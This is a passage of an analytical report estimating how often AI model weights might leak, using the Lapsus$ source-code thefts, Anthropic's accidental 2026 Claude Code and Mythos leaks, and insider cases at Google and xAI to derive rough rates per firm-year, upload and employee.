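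The group also said that Nvidia had hacked it in return and encrypted the stolen files. SiliconANGLE calls this claim unproven, and the group's own statements are weak evidence.

### Samsung, Microsoft, Rockstar and others

Samsung came next, in early March. The hardware news site TechPowerUp reported the theft of 190 GB of data, including the code that starts Samsung's devices, the code that checks users' accounts, and the algorithms for unlocking a device by fingerprint or face. The site treated this as unconfirmed, but the Board later listed 190 GB of source code as stolen and available for anyone to download.

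The files reportedly also included confidential source code from the chip designer Qualcomm. If so, the hackers got Qualcomm's code without breaking into Qualcomm. An AI developer that shares a checkpoint with a cloud provider or research partner runs the same risk.

Later in March, the group posted about 37 GB of Microsoft source code from more than 250 projects. A few days after the British arrests, it released 70 GB of data from Globant, an IT services firm, which confirmed a breach.

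The theft from Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, happened in September 2022. According to Lyon, Arion Kurtaj, who had joined Lapsus$ at 16, carried it out while on bail, from a hotel that police had moved him to for his own safety. He used a phone, a television and an Amazon Fire Stick, a cheap streaming device. The theft reportedly cost Rockstar $5 million.

Kurtaj pleaded guilty in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *GTA 6 Hacker's Guilty Plea Reveals How He Breached Rockstar* (2026) lists offences involving Rockstar, Uber, Revolut and the telecoms group BT/EE. The list does not mention Nvidia or Microsoft, despite the headline of Lyon's article. The plea covers the theft of 90 videos of an unfinished game. The evidence that he also took source code is weaker. The Board writes that attackers stole and published the code of two flagship games, but its footnote cites the hacker's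 own post on a fan forum.

The quality of the evidence varies as much as the volumes do:

| Company | Reported volume | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 TB | The group's claim. It released about 150 GB, and Nvidia confirmed a theft but no volume |
| Electronic Arts | 750 GB | Press reports from June 2021, before Lapsus$ was well known |
| Vodafone | 200 GB | The group's claim, which Vodafone said it was investigating |
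| Samsung | 190 GB | Size of the files that the group released |
| Globant | 70 GB | Size of the files that the group released |
| Microsoft | 37 GB | Size of the files that the group released |
| A telecoms provider, probably T-Mobile | None given | The FBI told the Board that attackers took source code |
| Rockstar Games | None given | The hacker's own post, for the source code |

The Board says its list of thefts mixes press reports, attackers' claims and disclosures by victims, but its wording doesn't reliably show which is which. For example, it writes that attackers "stole" over ten petabytes from a telecoms provider, ten thousand times the disputed Nvidia figure, and cites a security firm's profile of the group.

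### Attacks that failed

Some attacks failed, but the Cyber Safety Review Board describes only a few of them and gives no total. In one, Lapsus$ broke into an American telecoms provider and tried to take over the phone accounts of FBI and Defense Department staff, but extra protections on those accounts stopped it. In another, the attackers boasted of their access while they were still copying files, and the company noticed and cut them off. The Board's footnote for this case cites a post about the group in which Microsoft also wrote that it had helped some other organisations stop attacks before the intruders took or destroyed anything.

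Other intruders got in but took little. At a network equipment company, which the footnotes identify as Cisco, they took some login data and non-sensitive files from one employee's online folder.

The companies that did best had several layers of defence. Hardware security keys, which employees plug in or tap to log in, were the most resilient form of login because a caller cannot talk an employee into reading one out over the phone. Detecting odd account activity quickly and having a rehearsed response plan also helped. Attackers sometimes joined the meetings a victim held to respond to the attack, and in one case they took over a shared screen and deleted files while staff watched. Companies with a separate emergency channel could work unobserved. Expensive software for protecting employees' computers did little to stop attackers who deceived the employees.

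All of this evidence comes from interviews. The Board did not compare theft rates at companies with and without hardware keys, so its findings show which defences to prefer but not how much to reduce a theft rate taken from other cases.

### What carries over to checkpoints

The Board said the victims included some of the best-resourced and best-defended companies in the world, yet a loosely organised group with teenage members took code from them using methods security teams already knew about. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that a company's most valuable files are safe. The Board asked how companies could expect to hold off organised criminals or states if this group had beaten them so easily.

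These thefts may be a poor guide to how often checkpoints leak, because source code is harder to guard. Thousands of engineers need to read and change it every day, often from their own computers. Far fewer people need to copy a finished checkpoint, so a developer can restrict access to it much more tightly. Developers may not actually do so, however, and a company that stored its weights the way it stores its code would have little reason to expect them to be safer than Nvidia's code was.

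A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, a little less than Lapsus$ released from Nvidia. Thefts of that size did happen, and nobody stopped them in time. The record does not show how long the copying took, which matters a great deal in judging whether an alarm on outgoing data would have caught it. Interrupting a theft also protects a checkpoint better than it protects source code, because half of a checkpoint is close to useless while half of a company's source code is still worth having. The company that interrupted its attackers may still have lost some code, but the same interruption might have saved a checkpoint.

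The FBI told the Board that it knew of no case in which Lapsus$ sold stolen data and had found no evidence that anyone paid a ransom, though other experts said that some victims had paid. Many of the files ended up online, where they were used to threaten victims or show off the theft. A deliberately misaligned model's low commercial value therefore gives it only limited protection. A group that polls its followers to pick targets might find a model trained to be malicious more appealing than a better one trained to be helpful.

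### Why famous cases give no rate

Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft all lost source code within about a month, but this doesn't show that such thefts are very common. These companies are in the record because they lost source code, and governments don't write reports about the companies from which Lapsus$ took nothing.

The rate of theft for a given company is a product of two terms:

thefts per firm-year = attempts per firm-year × probability that an attempt succeeds

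The Lapsus$ record doesn't show how many companies the group tried to steal source code from, or how many times it succeeded. Six thefts would be a 60 per cent success rate if the group had tried ten large companies, but 3 per cent if it had tried 200. The news coverage would look the same in both cases, because the group announced its successes and mostly kept quiet about its failures. The Board's method could not correct for this, because it chose which victims to approach from those that had already made public disclosures.

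Few thefts stay hidden when the thieves boast about them, but quieter thefts can go uncounted. The Board complained of "chronic underreporting" by companies, and the FBI told it that some victims hire a private firm to clean up and never inform the authorities. The Lapsus$ cases may therefore be a fairly complete record of thefts by people who wanted an audience, but they provide almost no information about other thefts.

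Counting hackers' announcements can also overstate the number of thefts. In August 2026, hackers said they had taken 8.6 GB of source code from the American retailer Target. TechRadar's *Target may have suffered another damaging data leak* reports that researchers suspected them of recycling data from an incident that January, so the two announcements may describe a single theft.

### A count over firm-years

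A theft rate is usable only if the companies are chosen without regard to whether they lost anything. The counts below cover 2021 and 2022 and include a theft if the victim, the FBI or the Board treats it as real, which excludes Vodafone. The lists also omit telecoms companies, including the provider that was probably T-Mobile.

A first estimate uses seven very large American companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Over two years, they account for 14 firm-years. Two of them, Microsoft and Nvidia, were among the victims, so the rate is 2 ÷ 14, or 0.14 thefts per firm-year.

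Adding Adobe, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, IBM, Intel, Oracle, Qualcomm, Salesforce, Samsung, SAP, Sony and TSMC extends the list to twenty firms and the exposure to 40 firm-years. Samsung brings the thefts to three, so the rate falls to 0.075 thefts per firm-year. Qualcomm does not count as a victim here because its code reportedly leaked from Samsung. Counting it would raise the rate to 0.10.

A list of firms long enough to include Electronic Arts, Globant and Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, would also include many other firms of their size. If the list had 300 firms, there would be six thefts in 600 firm-years, or 0.01 per firm-year.

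The rate depends as much on the period chosen as on the list of companies. In October 2026, Meta disclosed that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code from its repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting service (Kovacs, 2026, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*). Counting thefts from the first seven companies from January 2021 to November 2026 gives at least three in about 41 firm-years, a rate of 0.07, which is half the rate for the two years in which Lapsus$ was active.

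| List | Period | Thefts | Firm-years | Thefts per firm-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 very large US companies | 2021–2022 | 2 | 14 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.52 |
| The same 7 | January 2021–November 2026 | 3 | 41 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| 20 large companies | 2021–2022 | 3 | 40 | 0.075 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| 300 companies (hypothetical) | 2021–2022 | 6 | 600 | 0.01 | 0.004 to 0.02 |

The estimates differ by a factor of fourteen, mostly because they use different lists of companies. Listing only the six victims would give an even higher rate of six thefts in 12 firm-years, or one theft per company every two years. That list would be absurd, but anyone who reasons only from the famous names is using something close to it.

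The intervals in the table are too narrow because they assume that thefts happen independently. The three thefts on the list of twenty came within about a month of each other, and the same group claimed all three. If police had caught its members in January 2022, the count might have been zero. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 3 ÷ 40, or 0.075, the same as the central estimate based on the three thefts. Two years of data on twenty companies are not enough to determine whether the risk is steady or the thefts were an isolated cluster.

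The table's count of thefts is also a minimum, because it comes almost entirely from a report about one type of attacker, and thefts by spies or other gangs would add to it. On the list of twenty, each extra theft raises the rate by 0.025. The longest list probably misses the most, because thefts from smaller companies attract less attention. For example, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that an attacker used a former employee's account to copy about 170 private repositories from CrowdSec, a security firm far too small for any of these lists.

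Even so, these rates don't differ wildly from the breach statistics, which suggested about 0.0055 trade-secret thefts per firm-year. The list of 300 gives roughly twice that rate, and the list of twenty about fourteen times. One would expect the short lists to give higher rates, because very large companies have more incidents than others and the two years were chosen because they contained a burst of thefts.

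Which list is right for an AI developer depends on which companies the developer resembles. The best-known laboratories attract the kind of attention that Nvidia and Microsoft do, so the shorter lists suit them better, while a little-known start-up or university group is closer to the companies at the bottom of the long list. In either case, the rate for one particular file would be lower, though these cases aren't enough to estimate how much lower. Microsoft, for example, lost code from some 250 projects, but a company of its size has many more.

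## Claude Code's source code, published by mistake in 2026

On 31 March 2026, people obtained the source code of Claude Code, a popular programming tool, because Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had accidentally published it. Until a few days earlier, Anthropic had also left drafts about an unreleased model where anyone could read them. Lapsus$ had to deceive employees and search company networks to get source code, but neither of these leaks involved an attacker. They are therefore evidence about accidental publication, which records of theft don't cover.

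### A debugging file in a public package

Programmers install Claude Code from npm, a public registry of software packages. Before publishing software, companies that want to keep their source code secret usually run it through a bundler, a program that turns the code into a form that computers can run but people find very hard to read. The bundler can also produce a *source map*, which links the bundled code back to the original so that the company's engineers can trace errors. Anyone else who has the source map can also use it to trace the bundled code back to the original.

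Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its source map. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X. VentureBeat reported that the file was 59.8 MB and that Shou had posted by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, so the file had been public for at most a little over a day before Shou's post. The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

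Accounts differ on where the original code was stored. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, writes that Anthropic appears to have uploaded it to npm. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the debugging file pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. If Axios is right, the leak required two mistakes by Anthropic, publishing the archive's address and letting strangers open the archive.

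Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. The company seems to have used "breach" to mean a break-in, whereas Verizon's breach figures include staff errors. Anyone counting leaks from company statements would miss this one if they looked only for admitted breaches.

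Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, was more specific about the cause in a post quoted in ITPro's *'There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated'*. He blamed the process, not any individual, and said the team had already improved the automation. Automation should prevent occasional manual mistakes, but an automated release system with a wrong setting will publish the wrong file every time until somebody notices.

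Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that someone seemed to have bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. The denial is not very reassuring, because if staff followed the normal process, that process had no effective check for a stray source map. Anthropic had reason to add one, since an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way thirteen months earlier, in February 2025, according to Nolan.

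### Copies, takedowns and a rewrite

Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had copied the code to GitHub within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks, which are copies of a project that GitHub users can make in a click or two. ITPro reports only thousands, perhaps because it relied on an earlier count. Developers quickly found dozens of unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. They also found code that appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

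Anthropic then tried to have the copies removed under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that lets copyright holders ask websites to take material down. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports more than 8,100 takedown requests, which the company soon cut back to just under a hundred specific copies. The larger figure probably counts GitHub repositories (project folders) rather than separate notices. GitHub can apply one notice to a whole network of copies. In March 2025, it processed an Anthropic notice against all 438 repositories in a network because Anthropic alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights (GitHub, 2025).

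Meanwhile, Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. The project, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, and heise online says it is still available after the takedowns. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files, which matters because copyright covers a program's text but not the ideas behind it.

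Anthropic's copyright claim to the original code may not be secure either. Claude reportedly wrote about 90 per cent of Claude Code, and American courts have refused copyright for works that AI produced entirely on its own. A developer that tried to use copyright to have leaked weights taken down could face a similar objection, because a training process, not a person, sets their values.

Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, wrote that Anthropic's staff had to put huge effort into limiting the damage. That effort may have been worthwhile for a commercial product, because a company benefits when its code is harder to find and competitors are nervous about using it. The same effort would help much less if a dangerous model leaked, because a few surviving copies may be enough to cause harm. If 40,000 people had copied a checkpoint and 99.9 per cent of them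 deleted it on request, 40 copies would remain.

### The Mythos drafts

The other mistake became public on 26 March, five days before the code leak. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explains that Anthropic kept its website material in a central store that anyone could query without logging in. The store made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. It held close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on the company's news or research pages, according to Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge security researcher who examined the material for Fortune magazine.

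Many of these files were unused banners and logos. The rest included details of a private retreat for chief executives and a draft blog post about a new model. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft called the model Claude Mythos, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the most capable model it had built. The company restricted access on the day Fortune told it about the problem. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" (a content management system, or CMS, is software for running a website) and said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems.

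The default setting made this mistake easy. When files are public by default, an employee who forgets to change the setting publishes the file and may never find out. With a private default, the same lapse means a colleague has to ask for access, so equally careless employees don't cause leaks.

Outsiders found both problems before Anthropic acted. Nolan gives no date for when the drafts first became readable, and Anthropic did not say in its published statements whether anyone else had already downloaded them. A person who found a valuable file and wanted to keep using it would have good reason to stay quiet, so the public record of such mistakes mostly contains cases in which the finder told somebody. AI coding tools may also help people find exposed files sooner, since they can write scripts to search public servers for unusual file names.

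Other companies have also exposed internal material by mistake. Nolan's examples include Google, which exposed internal documents at public web addresses, and Apple, which left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store website in late 2025, letting anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. Apple's mistake closely resembles the Claude Code leak, although the website's code is probably worth less to a competitor than the code of a leading coding tool.

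### How a checkpoint could get out the same way

Neither of Anthropic's mistakes exposed model weights. The closest equivalent for a checkpoint would be a wrong setting on a public hosting site such as Hugging Face, where researchers routinely upload models and each repository can be public or private. Someone who meant to share a checkpoint with a few colleagues could make it public by choosing the wrong option.

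Nvidia made a similar mistake shortly before it released its Nemotron 3 Nano model on 15 December 2025, when an employee accidentally uploaded the parent directory of the intended folder to Hugging Face. Winkler, in *Innovative and almost completely open-source*, describes how an observant reader spotted it, so Reddit users learned of the model early. The case shows that staff at a large AI company can upload the wrong folder to a public site and that strangers may notice quickly. It is weak evidence about leaked weights, because a directory can reveal a model's name without containing the model. Nvidia was also about to publish this model, so its staff may have taken less care than with a secret one.

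Mistakes of this kind are probably less likely with weights than with source code. A software company has to publish some version of its program so that customers can install it, and each release is a chance to include the wrong file. Customers who use a model over the internet never need its weights. Weights are also much larger. The 140 GB checkpoint in the earlier comparison with Nvidia's stolen files is more than 2,000 times as large as Claude Code's source map, and an engineer would probably notice if a routine update took hours longer than usual to upload.

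Size offers less protection when the upload is intentional. A researcher who puts a checkpoint in a repository that should be private expects a long upload, so they would not notice from how long it takes that the repository is public. A checkpoint in cloud storage can also become public without anyone uploading it again. If Axios' account of the Claude Code leak is correct, the package only had to contain the archive's address. A configuration file of a few kilobytes could similarly reveal a checkpoint's location, and strangers could download the weights if the storage was public.

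A developer can prevent most of these mistakes by keeping its weights on systems that have no connection to its publishing tools, and it has a strong commercial reason to do so for its best model. A small research group that studies deliberately misaligned models may instead use a public hosting site for convenience and upload many versions of a model. The misaligned model could therefore be more likely to be published by accident than a far more valuable one.

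### Counting mistakes per upload and per year

Each upload is a separate chance to choose the wrong setting, so a group's own upload history gives a better basis for estimating this risk than the number of years it has existed:

expected leaks per year = uploads per year × P(wrong setting) × P(someone downloads the file before the group corrects it)

Suppose a group makes 200 private uploads a year, one in 2,000 is made public by mistake, and somebody always downloads the file before the mistake is corrected. The group should expect 0.1 leaks a year, or one per decade. A checkpoint that it uploads four times would have a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking. These figures are invented, but a group could count its own uploads and check their settings. The chance that somebody downloads the file in time depends on how closely people watch the group's account. Enthusiasts look out for new models from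 Nvidia, while a little-known university group might correct its mistake before anyone visits the page.

If the group has made 1,000 private uploads without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per upload, by the rule of three. At 200 uploads a year, that rate would mean 0.6 mistakes a year.

Apple's App Store mistake is the one accidental publication of source code in the 41 firm-years counted earlier for seven very large American companies. This gives a rough estimate of 0.02 accidental publications per firm-year, compared with 0.07 thefts. The estimate is a minimum, because it relies on the examples in one news article and companies may have corrected other mistakes before anyone reported them.

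Leading AI developers may have a higher rate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together account for 5.75 lab-years between January 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic's two Claude Code leaks alone give 0.35 per lab-year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 1.26. The interval should be wider because both leaks involved the same product. The leaks also influenced the choice of period and companies. A product that receives frequent public updates also has many more opportunities for this mistake than a checkpoint that stays in storage.

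The period is also too short to show directly that weights are safer than source code. Even if none of the three companies had published unreleased weights by mistake in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.52 per lab-year, higher than the estimate for source code. The case for using a lower rate for weights therefore depends on how developers store and publish them, and it is much stronger for a model that never leaves a restricted system than for one that researchers keep on a public hosting site.

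## Insiders who take files: the Google trade-secrets case and insider-threat studies

Employees who can open a file for their job can steal it without breaking in, and copying it may look much like ordinary work. Each person with access to a checkpoint therefore adds a little to the chance that it leaks. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best documented insider theft at an AI developer when he copied more than a thousand confidential files. His prosecution produced a dated account of the theft, and companies rarely publish such accounts themselves.

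### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the graphics processors (GPUs) in the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection.

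The prosecutors' count of files grew during the case. They alleged more than 500 files when they first charged the former Google engineer in March 2024 (Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*) and more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. The Wire China gives their count as over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages. After the trial, the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentioned only "more than two thousand pages". That figure probably covers just the documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, which numbered 105 according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

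The seven categories of trade secrets in the indictment cover Google's own AI chips (called TPUs), its GPU machines, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card. None includes model weights. The indictment does not list the hundreds of other documents, but a PDF made from notes is an impractical way to move the billions of numbers in a large model, so it is safe to treat this as a theft of designs without weights.

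Ding's case provides almost no evidence about how hard it would have been to take Google's model weights, because there is no sign that he tried to take them and failed. He was setting up a company to sell computing infrastructure, and he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He needed design documents for that.

### Nineteen months to discovery

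Google had more security than most employers. It logged file transfers, monitored some of them with software meant to catch data leaving the network, and limited the access of employees who travelled to China. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Ding still uploaded files for almost a year without anyone stopping him.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. A colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google building in the United States so that he would seem to be at work.

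Google found the larger theft because Ding had presented himself as chief executive of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. Google learned of this on about 29 December, three days after he resigned, and suspended his access. Its investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

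The first upload went undiscovered for more than nineteen months, although Google's own records contained the evidence throughout. A thief who raised money more quietly might have left the country with the files, and the theft might never have become public, so the number of known insider thefts is a minimum. The case also shows a limit of logging as protection for a checkpoint, since a search that finds the theft months later can help convict the thief but is too late to stop the file from leaving.

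### How the case ended

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. According to Bloomberg Government, they also said that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. Prosecutors had alleged that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. The verdict means that the jury accepted the documents as trade secrets, but it does not establish how many people could open each one, which is needed to calculate a rate per person from the case.

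In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found evidence that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government", but no indication that Ding meant to give it trade secrets (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

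The acquittals don't affect a count of insider thefts, because Ding took the files without permission whoever he meant to benefit, though they would affect a count of spies. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which makes it more worrying that it went unnoticed for so long.

### xAI's claims against a former engineer

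In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of misappropriating trade secrets, breaking his contract, committing fraud and violating a state law on computer access. According to the allegations summarised in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, Li sold company stock in July, copied trade secrets to his own devices on the day of his second sale, and resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI says that it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs and that Li confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note.

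The US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to stop using his existing devices and accounts and any xAI files uploaded to them. The order protects the files during the case and is not a finding that he stole them.

xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had encouraged the thefts. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. In a passage quoted in the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, she wrote that Li and another former employee, Fraiture, had moved xAI's source code to personal devices, but that there was no indication OpenAI told them to. Judges generally take a plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so her wording does not prove the copying happened. She dismissed the amended suit in June, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*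 (2026) reports. That left the claims against Li himself to a separate case.

If xAI's account is right, it found the copying in about two and a half weeks, compared with nineteen months for Google. Both companies found out after the files had left. The reported allegations concern source code and trade secrets about Grok, xAI's model, so this is also not a known theft of weights. But it suggests that an engineer who has never dealt with a foreign government could steal weights just to keep useful work when changing jobs.

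### What insider studies count

The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Defense Department funds, has studied insiders for longer than almost anyone else. It did its early insider work with the Secret Service. Its researchers collect cases from court records, news reports and interviews. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analyses 48 cases in which an insider's main goal was to steal confidential or proprietary information.

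A collection like this can show how insiders behave once they decide to steal. CERT's researchers have reported that many take files in the weeks around their resignation. The allegations against Li fit that pattern. Ding's case fits it only in part. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, but he had begun uploading them nineteen months earlier. An employer that monitored only departing employees would have missed most of what he did.

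CERT's cases cannot show what fraction of employees steal, because the researchers started with people who had been caught stealing rather than following a fixed group of employees to see how many would. If 30 of the 48 thieves had been engineers, that would suggest engineers were especially risky only if they made up less than 30/48 of the people with access.

The Ponemon Institute, a private research firm, asks companies about insider incidents and what they cost. Its 2025 *Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* covers 7,868 incidents at 349 organisations, with an average annual cost of $17.4 million per organisation. Malicious insiders caused about a quarter of the incidents, and the report also counts those caused by careless or deceived employees. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the report.

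Ponemon's figures work out at 22.5 insider incidents per organisation, about 5.6 of them malicious. The malicious figure is more than 3,000 times what breach records suggest. Multiplying Cyentia's yearly probability for the information sector by Verizon's shares for confirmed disclosure and privilege misuse gives 0.084 × 0.65 × 0.03, or about 0.0016 malicious insider breaches per firm-year.

Much of the gap comes from how Ponemon chose its sample. Every organisation in it had had at least one material insider incident, so the average leaves out organisations that had none. If only one organisation in ten qualified, the average across all organisations would fall from 5.6 malicious incidents to 0.56, not counting any smaller incidents at the rest. The gap would still be more than 300-fold.

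The two sources also count different events. A security team that catches a salesman copying a customer list may report the incident to Ponemon, but the case may never reach Verizon's contributors. Cyentia's probability also counts each company at most once a year. Survey answers depend on what respondents remember and how they understand the question. DTEX benefits commercially from a large number, which is a reason to check the definitions closely, though it does not show that anyone inflated the results.

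Neither source gives a usable rate for thefts of valuable files. Ponemon's category of incidents is too broad and its sample is a selected group, while the breach records miss most incidents that employers handle privately. Even a rough rate per employee from Ponemon would require knowing how many people worked at these organisations. If the average were 10,000, there would be about one malicious incident a year for every 1,800 employees, and most of those incidents would involve files much less valuable than a checkpoint.

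### Five spies among a thousand employees

Some forecasters base their insider rate on espionage rather than on corporate studies. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. A supplement to it, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), assumes that about 0.5 per cent of employees with privileged access at the leading American AI company are compromised, meaning they are actively leaking secrets to the opposing side as spies or under coercion. Dean puts the company's relevant staff in 2024 at about 1,000, so the expected number of compromised employees is 5. The assumed share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026.

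At a share of 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one compromised person depends heavily on the number with access. It is 1 − 0.995^*N* for *N* people, provided that each person's chance is independent:

| People with access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

Dean supports the 0.5 per cent figure in a parenthetical remark, saying it is roughly consistent with the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. In that passage, Dean does not name the spies or explain who counts among the thousand.

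Historians have identified at least five people who worked at the project's American sites and spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. David Greenglass was a machinist there, and Oscar Seborer was an Army technician. George Koval, also in the Army, worked at plants in Tennessee and Ohio. These five make up 0.5 per cent of the top thousand people only if they all belong in that group, and by seniority the machinist and the two soldiers probably don't. Counting only Fuchs and Hall gives 0.2 per cent.

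The choice of a thousand people as the denominator matters even more. Nearly 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and five spies among them is about 0.004 per cent, less than a hundredth of Dean's figure. A narrower group is in principle the right denominator for checkpoint leaks, because most of those workers built or ran factories without knowing what the factories were for. But whoever defines that group has to do so without first looking at where the spies worked, because otherwise they could get almost any rate.

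The number of known spies has also grown. In 1960 the public knew about Fuchs and Greenglass. Hall's role became widely known only in the 1990s and Koval's in the 2000s, and the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Seborer in 2019. A count made in 1960 would therefore have been less than half of today's. Dean is right to assume that an AI company could have several spies without knowing of any.

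Like a leading AI company today, the Manhattan Project had a fast-growing staff and a technology that rival states badly wanted. But Fuchs and Hall, who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, had communist sympathies and volunteered to help a country that was then an American ally. An engineer today is less likely to have that motive and much more likely to have a lucrative offer from a competitor. Project staff also worked under military security and often lived behind fences, while employees of AI companies travel freely and change employers. Some of these differences make insider theft more likely today and others make it less likely, and I know of no way to estimate their net effect.

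The spies also passed on things that a person can remember or sketch. Dean's 0.5 per cent likewise concerns people with access to secrets, meaning anyone authorised to see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes (about ten pages of text) of sensitive information from the past month. Dean separately assumes that around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with the weights, but these need not be the people with access to the secrets. Stealing the secrets might mean sending out 1 kilobyte a month, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights, so a spy who could steal the secrets might be unable to steal the weights.

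The 0.5 per cent would also exclude Ding if the judge is right that he was helping himself and that there was no indication he meant to pass secrets to a government. A rate based on spies leaves out employees who steal to further their own careers, and the known cases at AI companies look more like that. The 0.5 per cent is best treated as an informed guess about state espionage, and Dean warns that many of the forecasts are highly uncertain.

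### From one person to one checkpoint

Dean's figure is also the share of employees who are spies at one moment, while a leak rate is a probability per year. If spies stay for two years on average, having five at any time among the thousand employees means 2.5 new spies a year, or 0.25 per cent of employees. If they stay for five years on average, it means one new spy a year, or 0.1 per cent.

An insider leak rate for weights needs three numbers:

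expected leaks per lab-year = people with access to the weights × yearly chance that one of them takes files × chance that the files include weights

The first number should include administrators and contractors who could copy the file, even if they never use the model. A laboratory can count them from its own access lists. It has to take the second number from elsewhere, and the Google case shows how much the result depends on who is counted. Ding's theft is one publicly known case in roughly five years, from 2022 to 2026. If 160,000 people could open many of the documents, as the defence said, that is one theft per 800,000 person-years. If only 1,000 people could open the most sensitive ones, it is one per 5,000 person-years, or 0.02 per cent a year.

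The narrower rate is more relevant to checkpoints, because few people have access to weights. It is still very uncertain, since a single event is compatible with a true rate from about a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times it. Google is also in the calculation because it had a theft. Adding similar companies with no known cases would lower the rate, while unknown thefts would raise it. If the public learns of one such theft in ten, the rate becomes 0.2 per cent a year, close to the yearly figures derived from Dean's assumption. This agreement is only weak support for either estimate, because Dean's assumption is about spies and the Google thief probably wasn't a spy.

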